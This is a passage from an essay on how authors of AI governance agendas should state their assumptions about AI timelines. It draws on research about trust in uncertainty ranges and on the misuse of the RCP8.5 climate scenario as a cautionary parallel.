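In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people have heard of *AI 2027*. He also expects the blame to reach the wider community around whoever named the year, so not naming a year may protect an author only partly.

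Forecast dates also shift for reasons other than a failed prediction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, compares two surveys of AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence. The 2022 respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and the 2023 respondents gave it the same chance by 2047. An author who had adopted the 2060 date would have looked out of date within a year. The review also describes a pattern in which forecasters place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small dataset.

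An author can reduce the risk by saying in advance what it would mean if a year passed without the predicted advance. In the invented distribution used for the emergency plan, AI has a 25% chance of being able to do all the work of AI research by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without that, the more likely outcome has happened, and the chance that AI reaches that point in 2029 or 2030 rises from 20% to 20 ÷ 75, or about 27%.

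Under the rewritten premise, the plan was worth its cost if the chance of a fast takeoff starting by the end of 2030 was above 5%. If the author's other estimates stay the same, that chance is now 80% × 27% × 40%, or about 8.5%, and the plan is still worth funding. If 2029 also passes quietly, the chance falls to 80% × (10 ÷ 65) × 40%, or about 4.9%, and the author should recommend stopping. Publishing this rule in 2026 would give critics in January 2029 something better to argue with than a date. The author would need to correct the rule if the quiet years brought other news, such as AI already doing most of the research.

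### Whether a range costs trust

Some authors fear that giving an honest range will make them look uninformed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a trial with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. A third read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Their average ratings were:

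| | Figure only | Figure with a range | Figure with a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to either rating, while the caveat lowered both. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments, they found that a range slightly lowered trust in the figure, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the caveat. In a live article on the BBC site, they showed some readers an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did.

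In the third experiment, people trusted a range less when it came without a central figure, so an author stating a timeline should probably give the median together with the interval. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

Those figures described the present, whereas a timeline is a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested both. The first experiment told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding the range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no statistically significant effect on trust in its source. The second gave some of 2,309 British adults a forecast of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week.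 Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 had no significant effect on trust, while a vague caveat again lowered trust in the number. The paper also cites an earlier study in which a range around future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists, so the evidence on forecasts is mixed.

An experiment on sea levels comes closer to a long-range forecast. Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues showed 1,174 Americans a prediction of sea-level rise over the next hundred years. When they added a best case of 1 foot and a worst case of 7 feet to the most likely rise of about 4 feet, the share of people with high trust in scientists increased by 7.9 percentage points. When they also said that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways, the share was 4.9 points lower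 than among people who saw only the single estimate.

An honest statement about AI includes both kinds of uncertainty. Ord can put numbers on his interval, but nobody has a good way to quantify the chance that researchers have misunderstood what AI still lacks. His interval is also much wider than any in these experiments. The top of the COVID-19 forecast was less than twice its central figure, while Ord's upper limit of 100 years is about eight times as far away as his median of 2038.

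An average close to zero can also result from two groups reacting in opposite ways. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier studies, between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An official who has to approve a plan could belong to either group. The experimenters studied members of the public, not people who decide on grants or budgets.

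Some evidence suggests that authors do better when they admit the limits of their work themselves. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* summarises a study in which college students read news articles about cancer research. The students rated scientists as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientists pointed out the limits of their own work.

### Sceptical officials and racing governments

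There is much less evidence about officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulating AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 among Republican local officials, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Officials' views can clearly change a lot in a year, but the survey didn't test how they react to a date or to the word "superintelligence". Mitre's testimony shows that a Senate subcommittee will listen to someone talk about AGI, at least if the speaker is from RAND. A new think tank with no reputation may fare worse.

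An author who worries about this can separate personal beliefs from the assumptions the proposal needs. The staffing proposal assumes that models will be dangerous but still within human understanding for some years. Its author might privately expect superintelligence in 2035. It is fair to leave that prediction out, because it would add nothing to the case for the engineers and could lead an official to reject a good proposal.

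The emergency plan is different, because it does little without a fast takeoff. An author who hides that premise might get an official's approval, but the official won't know what they approved and will have no reason to defend it at the next budget cut. The author can avoid the word "superintelligence" by writing "AI that can replace a company's researchers and, within a year, outperform top experts at nearly everything". Some officials will find this description just as implausible, but they will be rejecting the plan's real premise.

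The objection that stating short timelines encourages racing is harder to answer. Stix and Maas were already concerned in 2021 that public discussion of AI was drifting towards competition and "arms races". A minister who reads "AGI by 2030" might well conclude that their country must build it first. Warning people about a race may not be enough to prevent that reaction. GovAI (2019) surveyed Americans and concluded that communicating the dangers of a US–China arms race requires explaining the trade-offs between policies.

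But an early date justifies racing only if the minister also believes that the winner could control the system and would gain a lasting advantage from it. Barnett and Scher expect very capable AI soon but recommend a Halt, because they think the winner would probably lose control. So an agenda that gives an early date should also state its view on control. Leaving out the date also achieves less when the heads of AI companies publish their own early forecasts, since a minister will hear the date anyway. The objection is strongest against publishing something new, such as evidence that a rival country is a year ahead.

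Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 to test how predicted dates for AI affect public opinion. They told three groups that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and gave a fourth group no date. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), earlier dates generally did not increase concern about losing jobs, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three groups combined worried more about unemployment caused by technology than the fourth did, but they wanted the same policies.

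Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the researchers suggest that people may have found that date more believable. The article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which seems to conflict with the study's abstract.

So an early date did not alarm these people much or mobilise them. This is weak evidence about whether early dates encourage racing, since participants read a short text about jobs rather than a briefing about a rival power, and none of them was a government leader. The experiment could also have missed small effects, because each group had only about 610 people if the groups were equal. Participants may also have already expected early dates. In GovAI's survey, the American public put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years at 54%.

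### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

If every agenda has to include a timeline, many authors will write only that "AI timelines are highly uncertain", which would satisfy a checklist but give a funder no information. Climate research is a large natural test of whether naming a scenario is enough to stop people misreading it.

RCP8.5 is one of a set of scenarios that climate scientists use for the build-up of greenhouse gases. The number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Researchers developed RCP8.5 as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular writers widely described it as business as usual (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). Hausfather (2019), *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, noted that this phrase suggests a likely outcome if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. Critics thought the outcome unlikely even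 without such an effort, partly because the scenario assumes a dramatic expansion of coal use.

RCP8.5 spread widely. Pielke (2024), in *The Unstoppable Momentum of Outdated Science*, writes that his team's 2020 review found almost 17,000 peer-reviewed articles that used the scenario, and that by 2024 the number had passed 45,000, with about 25 new ones a day. The energy analyst Michael Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, counted 105,000 papers on Google Scholar that mention it. These figures don't separate appropriate use from misuse. Liebreich's view that perhaps most of the papers misuse the scenario is a guess, and some researchers have good reason to choose an extreme scenario, for example to study how ice sheets respond to strong warming.

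Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked scientists to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome and to use more realistic baselines. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, went further and called its misuse a failure of self-correction in science. By Pielke's figures, more than 28,000 articles used RCP8.5 between his 2020 review and 2024, so the criticism didn't end its use.

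Other scientists rejected parts of the criticism. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, found that the scenario matched total historical emissions to within 1% and was the best match for current and stated policies until mid-century. Critics answered that, by the same method, newer scenarios with lower emissions fitted the near-term figures much better. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive.

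The dispute most relevant to AI agendas is about disclosure. A reply to Pielke and Ritchie in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Scenarios and Reality* argued that the scenarios' developers and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had been explicit about what the scenarios contained and where their relevance ended. They may have been, but that didn't prevent the confusion. In its 2021 report, the IPCC attached no likelihood to the scenarios it assessed, but noted elsewhere that the likelihood of very high emissions was considered low. According to Pielke, it also called RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, "business as usual" many times in the same report. Readers who knew the scenario only by that name would probably have taken it for the expected future.

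Something similar happened with *AI 2027*. Even a full description of a scenario in the original document does little to help readers of later papers that borrow it, unless those papers repeat how likely the scenario is.

The comparison with climate modelling has limits. Climate modellers need identical inputs to compare results, which is why one scenario could spread through tens of thousands of papers. AI governance has no official scenario set, although several agendas may rely on the same few forecasts. Outsiders can also check emissions every year, whereas people already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Critics say RCP8.5 overstated the likely danger, but that isn't evidence of whether AI agendas overstate or understate theirs.

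A forecast can also fail because people acted on it. Liebreich reports that a new scenario paper recommends retiring RCP8.5 because it is "no longer" plausible, and calls the wording a fig leaf for scientists who had relied on the scenario for a decade too long. Climate policy may have made RCP8.5 implausible, or the scenario may never have been plausible. AI forecasters could face the same dispute if governments slow AI development and the early dates they forecast pass. Those who state that their forecast assumes no slowdown, as the AI Futures Project now does, will be better able to respond.

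Corrections can also help people who oppose action. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) complained that a Wall Street Journal op-ed dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather. Opponents of AI regulation could similarly quote an agenda that gives early arrival only a 10% chance. But the op-ed was useful to opponents of rapid cuts partly because the public had heard the worst case described as the expected one. An author who states the 10% chance from the start, and explains why it still justifies the work, leaves opponents less to expose.

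Authors can avoid boilerplate by tying the premise to a result. "Under a middle scenario, the estimated flood damage would be about half" is specific to one paper, whereas "This study uses a high-emissions scenario" could appear in any. The 5% threshold serves this purpose in the emergency plan, because another author who copied it would have to check whether it was true of their own plan.

### Four places to put a premise

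An author who accepts that readers need the premise still has to decide where to put it. Four compromises are available:

| Where the premise goes | What it does well | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A statement for the whole organisation | Costs little, and one update covers every paper | Staff disagree, so the wording becomes vague |
| The author's own forecast | Commits one named person and can be checked later | Readers mistake a belief for something the work depends on |
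| A technical annex | Holds probabilities and values without burdening officials | Most people never open it |
| A memo for funders only | Allows candour about politics and sensitive facts | Nobody else can check the reasoning |

An organisation-wide statement of assumptions suits a team with a common view, such as the MIRI team that recommends a Halt. It suits IAPS and GovAI less well, because their projects depend on different assumptions. They could publish the spread of their staff's forecasts instead of a consensus. A funder would learn more from "our researchers' medians run from 2029 to 2045" than from "we take advanced AI seriously".

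A personal forecast, like the one Ord published, shows readers whose judgment they are relying on without committing the author's employer to it. But a forecast alone can mislead. A median of 2030 for AI that overtakes the regulator's engineers would seem to rule out the staffing proposal, even though the proposal needs only a one-in-three chance that the engineers are ready first. The author has to state that condition along with the forecast.

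The separate conditional values, the interval and the rule about quiet years fit naturally in the annex. Relying on the annex is risky, though. The climate scenario RCP8.5 was carefully documented, but people used its name without that documentation. Repeating the plan's 5% threshold in the summary would reduce the risk.

A private memo is easiest to defend when publication would do harm, for example if the emergency plan depends on a known weakness in a company's security. It can also hold a frank estimate of whether a particular minister will cooperate. Hiding the main premise there is much harder to defend. If the author writes "fast takeoff by 2030" in the memo and discusses only good administration in the public version, officials who adopt the plan won't know its purpose, but the funder will. A leak would then damage trust in everything else the author had published. A simple rule is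 that the memo can add detail to the public version but never contradict it.
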